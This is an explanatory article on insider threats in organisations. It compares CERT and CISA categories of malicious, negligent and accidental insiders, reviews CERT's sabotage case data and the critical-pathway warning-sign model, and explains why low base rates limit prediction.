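# How investigators tell malicious insiders from negligent ones, and what carries over to AI agents

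## Insiders and the kinds of harm they do

An insider is a person who has or had authorized access to an organization's systems, data or premises, such as an employee, a contractor, a vendor who maintains a server, or someone who left last month. Some insiders steal, commit fraud or destroy things on purpose. Others do damage by mistake, by ignoring a rule, or because someone outside tricked them. Security researchers and government agencies study both groups under the heading "insider threat". After an incident, an investigator has to work out whether an insider did the damage and, if so, which kind.

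Suppose that at 18:51 on a Friday a retailer loses its production database, the live one that holds customers' orders. The system's records contain one entry for the loss: a database administrator's account issued a delete command, and the command succeeded.

At least four explanations fit that entry. In the sabotage version, the administrator learned that afternoon that she was losing her job, and she deleted the database to hurt the company. In the negligence version, she was clearing out old data. She knew the company required a colleague to review any such command before it ran on the live system, but she wanted to go home and skipped the review. The command contained an error that a reviewer would probably have caught. In the accident version, she followed every rule she had but typed the command into a window open on the live system instead of the one open on the test copy. In the stolen-account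 version, she was at dinner, and an outsider who had her password ran the command.

On 18 February 2025 a US federal contractor, Opexus, fired twin brothers during an online meeting. According to the Department of Justice, the brothers immediately began write-protecting and deleting databases, and over several hours they destroyed about 96 that held US government information. TechSpot reported that a federal jury later convicted one of them of conspiracy to commit computer fraud and of password trafficking. When it announced the charges, the Department of Justice had also alleged that, about a minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, the other brother asked an AI tool how to clear system logs. If that is true, carelessness is not a plausible explanation for the deletion.

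The case of KiranaPro, an Indian grocery delivery startup, is much less clear. In May 2025 the company lost its app code and the data on its servers. SC Media relayed an early account that attackers had come in through a former employee's account. The company then blamed the former employee, and Outlook Business' *KiranaPro Crisis Explained* treated insider sabotage as established. But Singh (2025), in *After its data was wiped, KiranaPro's co-founder cannot rule out an external hack*, reported that the chief executive had conceded that the company never deactivated the account when the employee left and that he could not rule out an outsider. The claim of sabotage by an ex-employee is therefore a guess about who was using the account.

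The FitnessKPI case is a clearer example of a stolen account, though the intruder copied data and deleted nothing. FitnessKPI is a Spanish firm whose software helps gyms analyse their members, and a hacker claimed to have taken the records of 1,848 members of a French gym. In Cybernews' *FitnessKPI denies data breach but confirms some logs still spilled*, the firm says it checked its access logs and found that a third party had logged in normally with a customer administrator's username and password, and saw only what that account was allowed to see. The firm has an obvious interest in an explanation that clears its own platform. Still, an unauthorised person was using an authorised account, which is a common source of confusion about insiders.

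### How CERT and CISA define the terms

CERT, the cybersecurity division of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, has studied insiders since 2001 and collected more than 3,000 cases. The seventh edition of its *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) defines an insider as an "individual who has or had authorized access to an organization's critical assets". Assets include people, information, technology and facilities, and an asset is critical if its loss would severely damage the organization's ability to do its work. An insider threat is the potential for an insider to use that access, "either maliciously or unintentionally", in a way that could harm the organization.

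The saboteur and the woman with two windows open both fall under CERT's definition. Gardner and colleagues note that they updated it to include unintentional threats as well as intentional ones, and workplace violence too. The narrower term "malicious insider" covers only the saboteur, because the glossary describes a malicious insider as one with "intent to harm".

CERT also sorts incidents into seven scenarios: theft of intellectual property, IT sabotage, fraud, misuse of authorized access, unintentional incidents, national security espionage and workplace violence. All of these describe what a person does except "unintentional incidents", which describes the person's state of mind. An investigator can't decide whether the deleted database belongs under IT sabotage or unintentional incidents without first determining what the administrator intended. The scheme is therefore useful for classifying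 closed cases but gives little help in resolving open ones.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the US Department of Homeland Security that advises organizations on protecting themselves, draws finer lines. CISA's *Defining Insider Threats* divides insider threats into unintentional and intentional, and then divides the unintentional kind again:

- Negligent insiders expose the organization to a threat through carelessness. They are "generally familiar with security and/or IT policies but choose to ignore them". CISA's examples are letting someone slip through a secure entrance behind you, losing a portable storage device with sensitive information on it, and ignoring messages to install security patches.
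- Accidental insiders cause a risk by mistake. They mistype an email address and send a sensitive document to a competitor, open an infected attachment in a phishing email (a message that impersonates someone trustworthy), or dispose of documents badly.
- Intentional insiders act to harm the organization "for personal benefit or to act on a personal grievance". CISA treats "malicious insider" as a synonym.

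CISA adds two more categories. Collusive threats are a subset of malicious ones, in which insiders work with an outside attacker, often a criminal who recruited them. Third-party threats come from contractors and vendors. This category overlaps with the others, since a contractor can also be careless or vengeful. CISA extends it to "indirect" threats, which are generally flaws in systems rather than people.

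### Where the schemes disagree

Negligence is hard to classify. CISA files it under "unintentional" but describes negligent insiders as people who choose to ignore policy. The two are consistent only if the harm is unintentional and the breach of policy is chosen. CISA's general definition, on the same page, lists "malicious, complacent, or unintentional acts", which treats complacency as separate from unintentional acts. The examples are inconsistent too, since someone who loses a memory stick has not usually chosen to ignore anything.

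The overlap between negligence and sabotage is more troublesome. CISA defines sabotage as deliberate action to harm an organization's physical or virtual infrastructure, including "noncompliance with maintenance or IT procedures". It also lists ignoring messages to install patches as an example of negligence. An administrator who leaves a server unpatched could therefore belong under either heading, depending on her purpose, which the server doesn't record.

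Schemes also differ in how they classify people whom outsiders trick. CISA counts a click on a phishing link as an accident. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance, a US trade association, lists phishing among unintentional threats in its *Categories of Insider Threats*. Gardner and colleagues similarly describe a phishing email that a financial institution caught before its recipient opened it as a prevented "inadvertent" incident. Security vendors often use different categories. Morey Haber of the security firm BeyondTrust, in SecureWorld's *Insider Threat Guide Puts AI Manipulation, Machine Identities on Radar* (2026), divides incidents into malicious, negligent and compromised. Giving stolen accounts their own category is an improvement, but this division has none for honest mistakes. The administrator who typed into the wrong window would presumably count as negligent, which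 seems unfair.

The sources also disagree, to a lesser extent, about malice. CERT's glossary requires intent to harm, which could exclude an employee who sells a customer list but feels no ill will towards the company. CISA covers him by including personal gain, and INSA also defines insider fraud by personal gain. CERT clearly means to cover him too, since fraud is one of its seven scenarios, so the gap is more in the glossary's wording than in CERT's practice.

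INSA reviewed more than 35 types of insider threat and concluded that the field had no uniform vocabulary. It proposed five categories: sabotage, theft of intellectual property or defence information, fraud, unintentional threat and workplace violence. Like CERT's scenarios, these mix kinds of harm with kinds of intent. INSA's general definition also covers people who act "in contravention of law or policy", wittingly or not, or who commit "destructive acts". The administrator who deleted a database in the wrong window broke no policy, so she meets this definition, if at all, only because the deletion was destructive, even though INSA's unintentional category describes her well.

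The schemes differ even over who is an insider. CISA includes people who know about an organization's resources, such as its pricing or strategy, as well as people with access to them, so someone who never had a login could qualify. Access is the more useful test for studying incidents that leave traces in systems and buildings.

A consistent vocabulary can borrow from all of these. A malicious insider uses access intending to harm the organization or to gain at its expense. Sabotage is deliberate damage to the organization's data, systems or operations. An unintentional insider causes harm, or makes it much more likely, through an act or omission without malicious intent. Unintentional insiders can be negligent, accidental or deceived. A negligent insider knew the rule or the risk and disregarded it, an accidental one made a mistake without disregarding a known rule, and a deceived one fell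 for an outsider's trick. A person can fit two of these categories. For example, an employee who dismissed a warning about a fake page and then entered her password on it was both deceived and negligent.

CISA revised its *Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* on 9 September 2026, six years after the first edition. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the revision adds case studies, statistics, and material on remote work, the use of AI to deceive, access control, visitor screening, and dismissals that go badly. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Issues Updated Insider Threat Mitigation Guide* gives much the same list, and neither outlet reports a new set of categories. According to Security Today's *CISA Expands Insider Threat Guidance* (2026), insider threats "may involve malicious conduct, negligence or unintentional actions", which again lists negligence alongside unintentional actions. A trade magazine's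 summary is weak evidence that the agency has reclassified anything, so the older definitions remain the better guide to how CISA divides insiders. They are not a guide to its position on AI agents, which the revision largely does not address.

### Three questions in place of one

Much of this disagreement comes from asking only whether an act was malicious, instead of asking separately whether the person had authorized access, acted deliberately, and intended the harm. Almost any combination of answers is possible.

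| Version of the deleted database | Authorized access? | Deliberate act? | Harm intended? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by the serving administrator | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sabotage after dismissal, through an account nobody closed | Not any more | Yes | Yes |
| Negligence | Yes | She chose to skip the review, but not to delete live data | No |
| Accident | Yes | She chose to run a command, but not on the live system | No |
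| Stolen account: the outsider | No, although the account had it | Yes | Yes, or he did not care |
| Stolen account: the administrator, if he tricked her | Yes | She chose to enter her password, but not to give it to him | No |

As FitnessKPI's case illustrates, whether an account had access is a separate question from whether the person using it did. Past and present access also need separate answers. The Opexus brothers remain insiders under CERT's definition because they once had access, yet the Department of Justice describes what they did after the meeting as access without authorization. Software permissions are also a poor record of what an organization allows. In the negligence version, the system let the administrator delete the database, but the company's rule required a review first.

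The second question is the ambiguous one, because nearly everything a person does is deliberate under some description. In all three versions of the example, the administrator meant to press those keys. The investigator needs to know whether she knowingly did the thing that was wrong. The negligent insider did, because she decided to skip a review that she knew was compulsory, but the accidental insider did not.

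A non-malicious violation is a deliberate breach of a rule, for convenience or to get work done, with no wish to harm. It need not cause any damage. If the administrator's command had been correct that Friday, she would have made the same choice, but the database would have survived and the company would have had no incident to investigate. Counting only the breaches that end in disaster is therefore a poor way to estimate how often people break the rule. Evidence of a deliberate breach answers the second question but not the third, so an investigator who finds that someone knowingly skipped a review has not shown that the person meant harm.

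### Three kinds of record

An access log records which account on a system did what, and when. It does not record motives, and linking an account to a person always requires other evidence.

A baseline is the usual pattern of activity of a person, role or system. Deleting tables at 18:51 looks odd for an administrator who always leaves at 17:00 but ordinary for one who does the clean-up every Friday evening. Gardner and colleagues recommend establishing baselines for both networks and the workforce.

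A timeline merges events from several records in chronological order. A dismissal meeting at 16:00 in the personnel department's notes makes sabotage a more likely explanation for the delete command. A stolen account becomes more likely if a door record shows the administrator leaving at 17:30 and a login from an unfamiliar country follows at 18:40.

These kinds of insiders are still hard to tell apart. Rex Booth, chief information security officer at the identity-security firm SailPoint, told SecureWorld that when someone uses legitimate credentials it is "incredibly difficult" to tell malicious intent from a mistake or a compromised account. In the same article, Mika Aalto of the training company Hoxhunt compared the search to looking for "needles in boxes of needles", since everyone under observation is an authorized user, mostly doing their job. Both men's companies sell products for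 this problem, so their claims should be discounted somewhat, but the KiranaPro case supports them.

### What depends on the answer

The company will treat the administrator very differently depending on which version it believes. A saboteur faces dismissal and perhaps prosecution, and she should lose her access before she learns that anyone suspects her. A negligent administrator may face discipline or retraining, and her manager should find out why she skipped the review. If the whole team skips it on Fridays, retraining one person will achieve little. There may be nothing to teach an accidental insider, so the sensible remedy is to change the system, for example by making the live window look nothing like the test window or by requiring two authorized people to be present for a deletion. CISA acknowledges that organizations cannot prevent every accident, only reduce their number and limit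 the damage. If an outsider had the password, punishing the administrator won't remove the intruder, who may still have access.

When investigators mistake an accident for sabotage, an innocent person can lose her job or go to prison, and her colleagues may well decide to hide their own mistakes. If investigators mistake sabotage for an accident, the saboteur keeps her job and her access.

The retailer can restore a backup, suspend the account and preserve the logs that same evening, whichever version is true. Some preventive measures also work in either case. TechSpot attributes the Opexus losses partly to a failure to cut off the brothers' access when they were dismissed. KiranaPro left a departed employee's account open, and closing it would have kept the intruder out whether that was the ex-employee or a hacker. According to ExecutiveGov, CISA's revised guide lists access control that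 limits both deliberate and accidental harm as one mark of a good programme.

Decisions about the person can wait longer and need more people. In January 2026 CISA published separate guidance on assembling a multi-disciplinary team for insider cases, according to Inside Privacy. Security Today reports that the September revision recommends a team of physical security, human resources, information technology, legal and privacy staff. In the retailer's case, the IT department knows about the delete command, human resources knows about the 16:00 meeting, and whoever manages the front door knows when the administrator went home.

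## What CERT's case files show about malicious insiders

CERT's understanding of malicious insiders comes from case files it began collecting with the US Secret Service. The two organizations started working together in 2001. Their joint Insider Threat Study began in January 2002, according to *The "Big Picture" of Insider IT Sabotage Across U.S. Critical Infrastructures* (Moore, Cappelli and Trzeciak, 2008). The Secret Service supplied behavioural psychologists from its National Threat Assessment Center, which had earlier looked for ways to spot violent people before they acted. CERT supplied specialists in computer networks. Together they gathered about 150 incidents from 1996 to 2002, all in US critical infrastructure, which includes banking, energy, telecommunications and government.

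The project's first report, in August 2004, covered 23 incidents in banking and finance. The second, in 2005, covered sabotage in all the sectors. *Insider Threat Study* (Kowalski, Cappelli and Moore, 2008) covered information technology and telecommunications.

### From case file to data

For their sabotage report, *Insider Threat Study* (2005), Keeney, Cappelli and colleagues searched news databases, court databases and the Secret Service's computer-fraud investigations for incidents in which a current or former employee or contractor had intentionally exceeded or misused authorized access. Because that definition excludes accidents, the study could not show how saboteurs differ from people who make mistakes.

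For each incident, the researchers started from the damage and worked backwards to when the insider first had the idea, noting what he had said and done. They read investigators' reports, court records and news articles, and interviewed one of the saboteurs and people at 25 companies and 39 police or prosecuting agencies. They then coded each case by answering the same several hundred questions about the planning, the harm, how the organization detected the attack and identified the attacker, and the insider's history and technical skill. For example, if a court record describes a man logging in from home at midnight, the coder records remote access and an attack outside working hours. The team can then count how many other cases have the same answers.

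Many files had gaps. Keeney and colleagues calculated each percentage only from the cases that had an answer, and added a footnote wherever more than a tenth of the answers were missing. The coders also knew how each case ended, which is a less visible problem. An argument with a colleague would look trivial in most personnel files, but it is easy to record as a warning sign when the coder knows the employee later wiped a server.

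### The 49 sabotage cases

Most of the saboteurs had technical jobs (86%), and system administrators were the largest group, at 38%. Employers had given 90% of the saboteurs administrator or other privileged access when hiring them. At the time of the attack, 59% no longer worked for the organization. Of those who had left, 48% had been fired and 38% had resigned. Ninety-six percent of the saboteurs were men.

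Revenge was at least part of the motive in 84% of the cases. Some event set off the attack in 92%, most often a dismissal (47%), a dispute with a current or former employer (20%), or a demotion or transfer (13%). Moore and colleagues later described all of these triggers as negative events at work, which goes slightly beyond the original wording.

Few of these people seem to have acted on impulse. Sixty-two percent had made plans, and 47% took visible steps beforehand, such as stealing copies of backups. In 27% of the cases the preparation was technical, such as building and testing a logic bomb, which is malicious code that waits for a set time or event before it runs. In 31% of the cases, other people, usually coworkers, knew something about the insider's plans or activities.

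Eighty percent of the saboteurs had also attracted attention beforehand for behaviour such as lateness, truancy, arguments with coworkers or poor work. Twenty percent had threatened harm, though only one of them threatened the target directly. Many people who never sabotage anything are also late or argue with coworkers, and the study has no comparison group of such people.

Fifty-eight percent attacked outside normal working hours, but timing alone is weak evidence of malice. For someone who works 40 hours, 76% of the week is outside working hours, and administrators often do maintenance in the evening or at weekends. The retailer's administrator would fit this part of the profile whether or not she meant any harm.

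The insider attacked entirely by remote access in 56% of the cases and partly by remote access in another 8%. Only 43% of the saboteurs had authorized access at the time. In 26% of the cases the employer had never disabled a departed worker's access, and in 31% the insider got in even though the employer had disabled it. A third of the saboteurs used someone else's username and password, and a fifth used an unauthorized account that they had created. Insiders also got in through accounts shared among administrators. In 65% of the 26 cases with information on this point, the organization did not change shared passwords when someone left.

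Only 30% of the saboteurs used their own username and password, so the account name in a log often did not identify the attacker. Most (76%) tried to hide their identity, their actions or both. Investigators used system logs to identify the insider in 70% of the cases, and remote-access logs were the most common kind. They also used phone records (28%) and the network address of the insider's own computer (33%).

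### How CERT explains sabotage

Percentages don't show how one event led to another, so Moore and colleagues built a model of sabotage from the 30 of the 49 cases whose files held enough information. They used system dynamics, a technique for describing problems in which effects feed back on their causes. CERT also wrote a fictional training case about Ian Archer, an administrator at a company called iAssemble. *A Risk Mitigation Model* (Cappelli, Moore and Shaw, 2006) gives the timeline of the case, which illustrates most of the steps in the sabotage model.

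1. The insider comes to expect something, such as control of the network or freedom to store his own files on it. Under lax managers, each expectation that the company meets encourages a bigger one. Archer joined when the company was founded and built its network.

2. An event takes that thing away. A new supervisor enforces the rules, a bonus is smaller than usual, or a promotion goes to someone else. The insider now has an unmet expectation and becomes disgruntled. At iAssemble, the company hires someone else as lead administrator.

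3. The disgruntlement affects his behaviour. He quarrels, comes in late or does worse work, and the organization finds out only if somebody is paying attention. A coworker files a harassment complaint against Archer.

4. Managers punish him. The punishment may stop the bad behaviour, or it may make him angrier, which leads to more bad behaviour and more punishment. Moore and colleagues think the outcome depends largely on the person. iAssemble reprimands Archer.

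5. He acquires access paths that the organization does not know about. An access path is any route to a critical system, such as a secret "backdoor" account or a colleague's password. A known path can also become an unknown one, for example when a manager approves someone's use of a shared password and then forgets or leaves. Hidden paths make it easier to conceal further preparations, which may embolden a cautious insider. Archer learns a junior colleague's password, creates a backdoor and bullies a coworker into handing over backup tapes.

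6. Managers who trust their staff let monitoring lapse. They then discover fewer warning signs, conclude that the risk is low and trust their staff even more. Moore and colleagues call this the "trust trap".

7. The organization dismisses him and closes the access paths it knows about, and he comes back through the others. After iAssemble fires Archer, he logs in remotely through his colleague's account and uses the backdoor to plant a logic bomb.

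The 30 cases fit this model closely. In 97% of them the insider had been through a stressful event, in 87% he made technical preparations that the organization failed to detect, in 75% he created unknown access paths, and in 93% he exploited weak access controls. But the model came from the same cases, so they don't test it independently. Moore and colleagues say that findings from comparing cases "cannot be generalized with any degree of confidence" to other cases of the kind. They also base their recommended countermeasures on expert opinion, because the files rarely showed whether a countermeasure worked.

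Some steps have much better support than others. Moore and colleagues report that all 30 insiders had unmet expectations, but this is not very informative because they define an unmet expectation as any unsatisfied assumption about what the organization will or won't do. Anyone surprised by their own dismissal meets that definition. Moore and colleagues also report that all 30 showed "personal predispositions" towards malicious behaviour, whereas two years earlier Cappelli and colleagues had marked predispositions as unknown in at least 40% of their sabotage cases. The signs that Moore and colleagues list range from bullying coworkers to seizure disorders, and it is hard to see why a seizure disorder would lead to sabotage.

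The claim about punishment is plausible but hard to establish from these files. Sabotage often followed a sanction, but people who behave badly at work tend to be sanctioned anyway, and the files include nobody who calmed down after a reprimand. Even in CERT's fictional case, Archer tests his malicious program in the winter and is reprimanded in the spring, so the reprimand didn't cause him to start. The claim about access paths is the strongest, because an investigator can check records to see whether an account stayed open.

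### Fraud and theft look different

The profile of the saboteur does not suit other malicious insiders. Cappelli and colleagues' 2006 slides sort 116 cases into 54 of sabotage, 44 of fraud and 40 of information theft. Those numbers add up to 138 because some cases belonged to more than one type. InformIT's *The CERT Guide to Insider Threats* adds detail about people who steal intellectual property, such as source code, designs and strategic plans. These are the typical patterns:

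| | Sabotage | Fraud | Theft of intellectual property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | Former employees, mostly men, in highly technical jobs | Current employees, men and women equally, in non-technical jobs below management | Current employees, mostly men, often scientists, engineers, programmers or salespeople |
| Why | Revenge for something that happened at work | Greed | An advantage in a new job or business, or a sense that the work belongs to them |
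| When | Outside working hours, usually after leaving | During working hours | During working hours, usually shortly before leaving |
| How | Remotely, through backdoor, shared or colleagues' accounts as well as their own | At work, through their own account and with ordinary commands | At work, through their own account, though half also compromised another one |

Very few of the people in CERT's database who stole intellectual property did so to sell it, according to a chapter on InformIT, though CERT's researchers had expected money to be the motive. Most took it to a new employer, their own company or a foreign government or organization. The database contained no system administrators who had stolen intellectual property, but according to the chapter, administrators may be stealing it without getting caught.

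Part of this finding comes from how CERT drew the categories. The 2006 slides list financial motives first for information theft. Cappelli, Moore and colleagues (2009), in *Common Sense Guide to Prevention and Detection of Insider Threats*, re-examined 118 cases of theft and fraud and regrouped them by purpose. One group took or altered information for money, and outsiders had recruited half of them. The other group took information for a business advantage. Silowash, Cappelli and colleagues (2012), in *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats*, replaced those groups with "fraud" and "theft of IP", and counted theft of information as fraud if it led to an identity crime. An employee who sells customers' card details to criminals is therefore now counted under fraud and no longer as a thief with a financial motive.

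CERT also found that almost every sabotage case followed one pattern, while theft cases followed two. About half the theft cases involved what CERT calls an Entitled Independent, who acts mainly alone and takes information to a new job or their own business. The rest involved an Ambitious Leader, who recruits other insiders to steal for some larger purpose.

Fraud and theft are harder to see in an access log than sabotage. Saboteurs often break something, and many prepare in ways that an organization could detect. Thieves usually copy files they open for their normal work, from their own desks and accounts, so there may be nothing to detect until they copy them. Intent can also be hard to judge, because Cappelli and colleagues note that some people in the information-theft cases did not realize that what they did was wrong. An engineer who copies his own designs in his last week may think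 of them as his portfolio.

### What the repository contains now

CERT kept collecting cases after the original study. By 2009 it had about 250, and Cappelli and colleagues analysed 190 of them, excluding those that lacked information or were still in court. Silowash and colleagues had more than 700 cases and analysed 371. The collection had over 1,500 cases in the CERT National Insider Threat Center's *Common Sense Guide to Mitigating Insider Threats, Sixth Edition* (2018) and over 3,000 in the seventh edition, by Gardner and colleagues. Until 2012 CERT's research drew only on incidents inside the United States.

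Where the seventh edition's charts state a total, it is between 1,179 and 1,515 incidents, at most about half of the repository. The chart of incident types covers 1,314 incidents and labels theft of intellectual property, fraud and sabotage. The labeled numbers add up to 1,079, so the other 235 incidents probably belong to unlabeled types, such as misuse of access. The mix of victims is also very different from the 2005 study, in which information and telecommunications companies suffered 63% of the 49 sabotage incidents. In the seventh edition, which counts every type of incident, finance and insurance lead with 28%, followed by public administration with 20%, and information technology has only 6.5%.

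Gardner and colleagues also count stressors, the events that may push a person towards a harmful act:

| Stressor | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Termination | 375 |
| Resignation | 245 |
| Change of position within the organization | 55 |
| Merger or acquisition | 43 |
| Emerging financial problems | 33 |

Departures clearly dominate, but the chart gives no total, so we can't calculate percentages. "Stressor" may be the wrong word for many of the resignations. A salesman who accepts a job with a competitor and then copies the customer list may not have been under stress, and his resignation may have been part of the plan. The figures are better evidence that incidents cluster around departures than that departures cause them.

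The most common method of sabotage was modifying critical data (135 incidents), followed by deleting it (91), as in the retailer's case. General denial-of-service attacks, which make a system unavailable, were third (79), ahead of malicious code (42) and social engineering, or manipulating people (35). Email was the most common way to take data out of an organization (141 incidents), ahead of removable media (90) and paper (80).

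### Who gets into the repository

According to Gardner and colleagues, the repository holds publicly disclosed incidents in which the perpetrator "was charged and convicted or found liable" in a criminal or civil action. They argue that collecting incidents is one of the most reliable ways to get data on insiders, since concerns about privacy or validity limit alternatives such as surveys and synthetic data. Court findings also give researchers facts that somebody has tested. But the files omit insiders who were never caught and cases that an employer kept quiet or could not prove, which limits how well the figures can predict who will attack.

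CERT has not always applied the rule so strictly. In the 2005 study, 90% of the saboteurs faced criminal charges. Of those charged, 83% were found guilty and 5% pleaded no contest, or roughly 39 of the 49 saboteurs in total. Keeney and colleagues describe one incident in which a city employee resigned by agreement and faced no charges. By 2012 CERT held more than 700 cases, but only the 371 it analysed had definitely ended in a finding of guilt. Either courts have since decided most of the others, or the rule fits the cases CERT prefers to analyse better than it fits the whole collection.

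Gardner and colleagues list unintentional incidents among the scenarios they derived from the repository, even though the rule seems to exclude them. Civil liability probably explains this, since a court can find someone liable for negligence without finding that he meant harm. Some criminal offences don't require an intention to harm either. Gardner and colleagues say their cases show malfeasance, misfeasance or nonfeasance, which mean roughly doing something wrongful, doing something lawful badly, and failing to do one's duty. They place each case on a "malicious or unintentional motivation scale".

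CERT's files can include a negligent insider whose employer or customers took him to court, but such people must be a small and unusual minority of those who cause harm without meaning to. Companies rarely sue an employee for typing a command into the wrong window. If the retailer's administrator had deleted the database that way, her case would almost certainly never have reached CERT, while a saboteur who deleted it might well appear in the next edition.

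## Warning behaviours before an insider attack and how far they predict

Most of the saboteurs in CERT's files had worried or annoyed somebody at work before they attacked. The best-known guide to spotting similar behaviour in current employees is the critical pathway. Its main author is Eric Shaw, a psychologist who moved from counterterrorism to the study of insiders and worked with CERT on sabotage.

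### The critical pathway

In June 2015 Shaw and Sellers, in *Application of the Critical-Path Method to Evaluate Insider Risks*, argued that people who attack their own organizations tend to pass through the same stages in roughly the same order. They bring certain predispositions to the job, come under stress, start behaving in ways that worry other people, and get a bad response from the organization before they commit the hostile act. Shaw and Sellers also argued that risk grows as these factors accumulate, that very few employees ever have all of them, and that a good intervention can take a person off the path.

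One of their examples is Chelsea Manning, the US Army intelligence analyst who gave WikiLeaks hundreds of thousands of classified documents in 2010.

Predispositions are what a person brings to the job, including psychiatric or medical conditions that affect judgment, difficulty getting along with people, a history of breaking rules, and contacts with hostile or competing groups. In Manning's case, Shaw and Sellers list long-standing psychological problems, bullying, an incident in which she pulled a knife on her stepmother, and old ties to hackers. They also list a diagnosis of gender identity disorder, without explaining how it relates to leaking documents.

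Stressors can be good or bad events, since a promotion also requires adjustment. Manning's were all bad: divorce and alcoholism in the family, a forced move, failure at school, lost jobs and trouble in the army.

Concerning behaviours are actions that colleagues or systems could notice as a warning. In Manning's case, superiors recommended discharging her during basic training. The army later reprimanded her for posting a YouTube video showing the inside of a secure room for classified work, and referred her for psychiatric treatment. She reacted violently to counselling about her performance, and the army demoted her and planned to discharge her.

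An organization can respond poorly by ignoring the signs, investigating them badly, or dismissing someone in a way that makes matters worse. The army ignored both the recommendation to discharge Manning and psychological advice not to deploy her. After a violent episode, it took away her weapon but not her access to classified material.

Malicious insiders usually make some preparations before the hostile act. Manning offered her material to two news organizations and was in touch with hackers who knew about her grievances and plans.

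Leaving her access open looks like a plain mistake, whatever anyone could have known about her intentions. Most of the other entries are much less distinctive than they seem. *An Evaluation of the Utility of Expanding Psychological Screening* (Baweja, McGrath and colleagues, 2019), a study for the US Defense Department's personnel security research centre, PERSEREC, cites an estimate that about a third of military recruits leave during their first term. About 80% of them go because of behavioural problems or unsatisfactory performance. That is roughly a quarter of all recruits, and hardly any of them leak anything. Shaw and Sellers themselves say that only a "small minority" of people with the predispositions go on to act.

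Their evidence for the order of the stages is also thin. They say research has shown that the factors accumulate in roughly the sequence of their diagram, but they cite an unpublished 2010 manuscript, and later in the article they leave it to future research to test whether events occur in that order. They also claim that dismissed employees committed more than 80% of the sabotage against critical infrastructure systems. By Keeney and colleagues' figures, the share was about 28% in their 49 sabotage cases. The two figures may describe different sets of cases, but the gap is very wide.

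### Scores for known good and known bad employees

Shaw has since worked with another clinical psychologist, Mark Lenzenweger, to develop a numerical score based on the pathway. Raters add up points for predispositions, stressors, concerning behaviours and the pathway's other elements. Most items count equally, but recent stressors count more than old ones.

In 2022 the two psychologists reported a pilot study with three groups. "Known good" employees averaged 14.8 points, people referred for investigation 27.0, and "known bad" cases from the archives 51.7.

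This is the order we would expect if the score works. However, they reported only the averages, without saying how many people were in each group, how widely the scores varied, or whether the raters knew which group a person came from. Differences in the files may also explain some of the gap in scores. Investigators who have caught a spy ask about his drinking, debts and family, and nobody does this for an employee with a clean record. If the score simply adds up points, people with thicker files will tend to score higher. Managers presumably referred the middle group for investigation because of odd behaviour, which the score counts, so this group would score above average even if none of them had planned anything.

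The psychologists also scored some people repeatedly and found that their scores rose as the hostile act approached. That is encouraging, but a fair test would also need to include people whose scores rose in the same way and who then did nothing.

They described all this as preliminary and promised a full report. Shaw's next account of the work, in CREST Security Review (2024), a magazine from a British research centre on security threats, does not mention one. He writes that more than 2,000 practitioners have taken part in training on the pathway. He also says that raters using a two-hour scoring tool agree well with one another and that a 20-minute index gives closely similar results, but he provides no figures for either claim. Even if both claims are true, the scores may not predict attacks, because two raters can agree about how troubled someone is without knowing whether he will attack.

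Lenzenweger and Shaw (2022), in *CPIR Index (CPIR-I)*, offer the index for $30 as a way to estimate the risk that a member of an organization will commit an insider act, and their company charges for training. They have disclosed the training income. Their commercial interest doesn't make the score wrong, but it is a reason for someone else to validate it.

Some of Shaw's other research used a better comparison. He reports that employees whose messages contain unusual levels of anger, blame and a sense of victimhood differ from colleagues who are merely unhappy. In his 2024 article, he describes the first group as having shown "insider risk indicators", so the software may only be matching one set of warning signs with another. In 2022 he and Lenzenweger described the same research as identifying people who went on to commit insider acts, which would be a much stronger result.

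A separate team built a scale for rating personality traits that experts associate with security risk. In the scale's first study, Marin-Avellan, Shechter and colleagues (2021) tested it on 1,201 clinical patients and found that it correlated with other measures related to risk, such as how badly a patient was functioning overall. The scale therefore seems to measure something real about patients, but an employer cannot use this result to predict which staff will steal or sabotage.

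### The insiders nobody caught

Shaw and Lenzenweger admit that everyone in the cases behind the pathway had been investigated and caught, and that they had typically been prosecuted. They compare the problem to Berkson's bias, which arises when medical researchers study only hospital patients. Two conditions can appear linked among these patients simply because either one makes a person more likely to be admitted.

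Suppose 100 insiders steal data. Half are erratic and quarrel with their managers, and half are quiet and pleasant. If investigators catch 80% of the erratic thieves and 20% of the quiet ones, the case files will contain 40 erratic thieves and 10 quiet ones. A researcher would conclude from these files that 80% of thieves are erratic, when the true figure is 50%. A company that then watched its erratic staff more closely would catch even more of the erratic thieves, and the next set of files would seem to confirm that most thieves are erratic.

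We don't know how large this effect is for real insiders, because nobody has a list of those who were never caught. It should be smaller for sabotage, which the victim usually notices, than for spying or quiet theft. The two psychologists accept that their method suits people who stand out and could miss those who move towards an attack while showing few signs of it.

Their example of such a person is Ana Montes, a Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who spied for Cuba. But in 2015 Shaw and Sellers had used Montes to illustrate the warning signs, citing her summers with family in Puerto Rico, where her father campaigned for independence; her university year in Madrid, where Cuban intelligence may have recruited her; her poor relations with colleagues; and her departure from an urgent Pentagon meeting during a crisis. The same woman has illustrated both visible warnings and their absence,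 so the signs are probably easier to find once we know that someone is a spy.

### Ten attackers among 10,000 employees

Even an excellent test would predict insider attacks poorly because they are rare. The base rate is how common something is in a population before we consider evidence about a particular person. Suppose 10 of a company's 10,000 staff will attack it, and its test detects 90% of attackers and wrongly flags only 1% of everyone else.

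The test raises true alarms on 9 of the 10 attackers. It also flags 1% of the other 9,990 people, which is about 100. Of the 109 people it flags, 9 are attackers, so any given alarm has about an 8% chance of being right. In general, if *p* is the share of attackers, *d* the detection rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alarms that are correct is

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Changing one number at a time shows which of them matters most:

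| Test | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detection, 1% false alarms, all staff | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Detection raised to 100% | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| False alarms cut to 0.1% | 9 | 10 | 47% |
| Original test, used only on 1,000 staff who include 8 of the attackers | 7 | 10 | 42% |

Reducing false alarms helps a great deal, as does testing a group in which attackers are more common, but catching every attacker barely helps. Repeating the test makes things worse if false alarms fall on people at random, because a monthly test would flag more than 1,100 innocent employees within a year.

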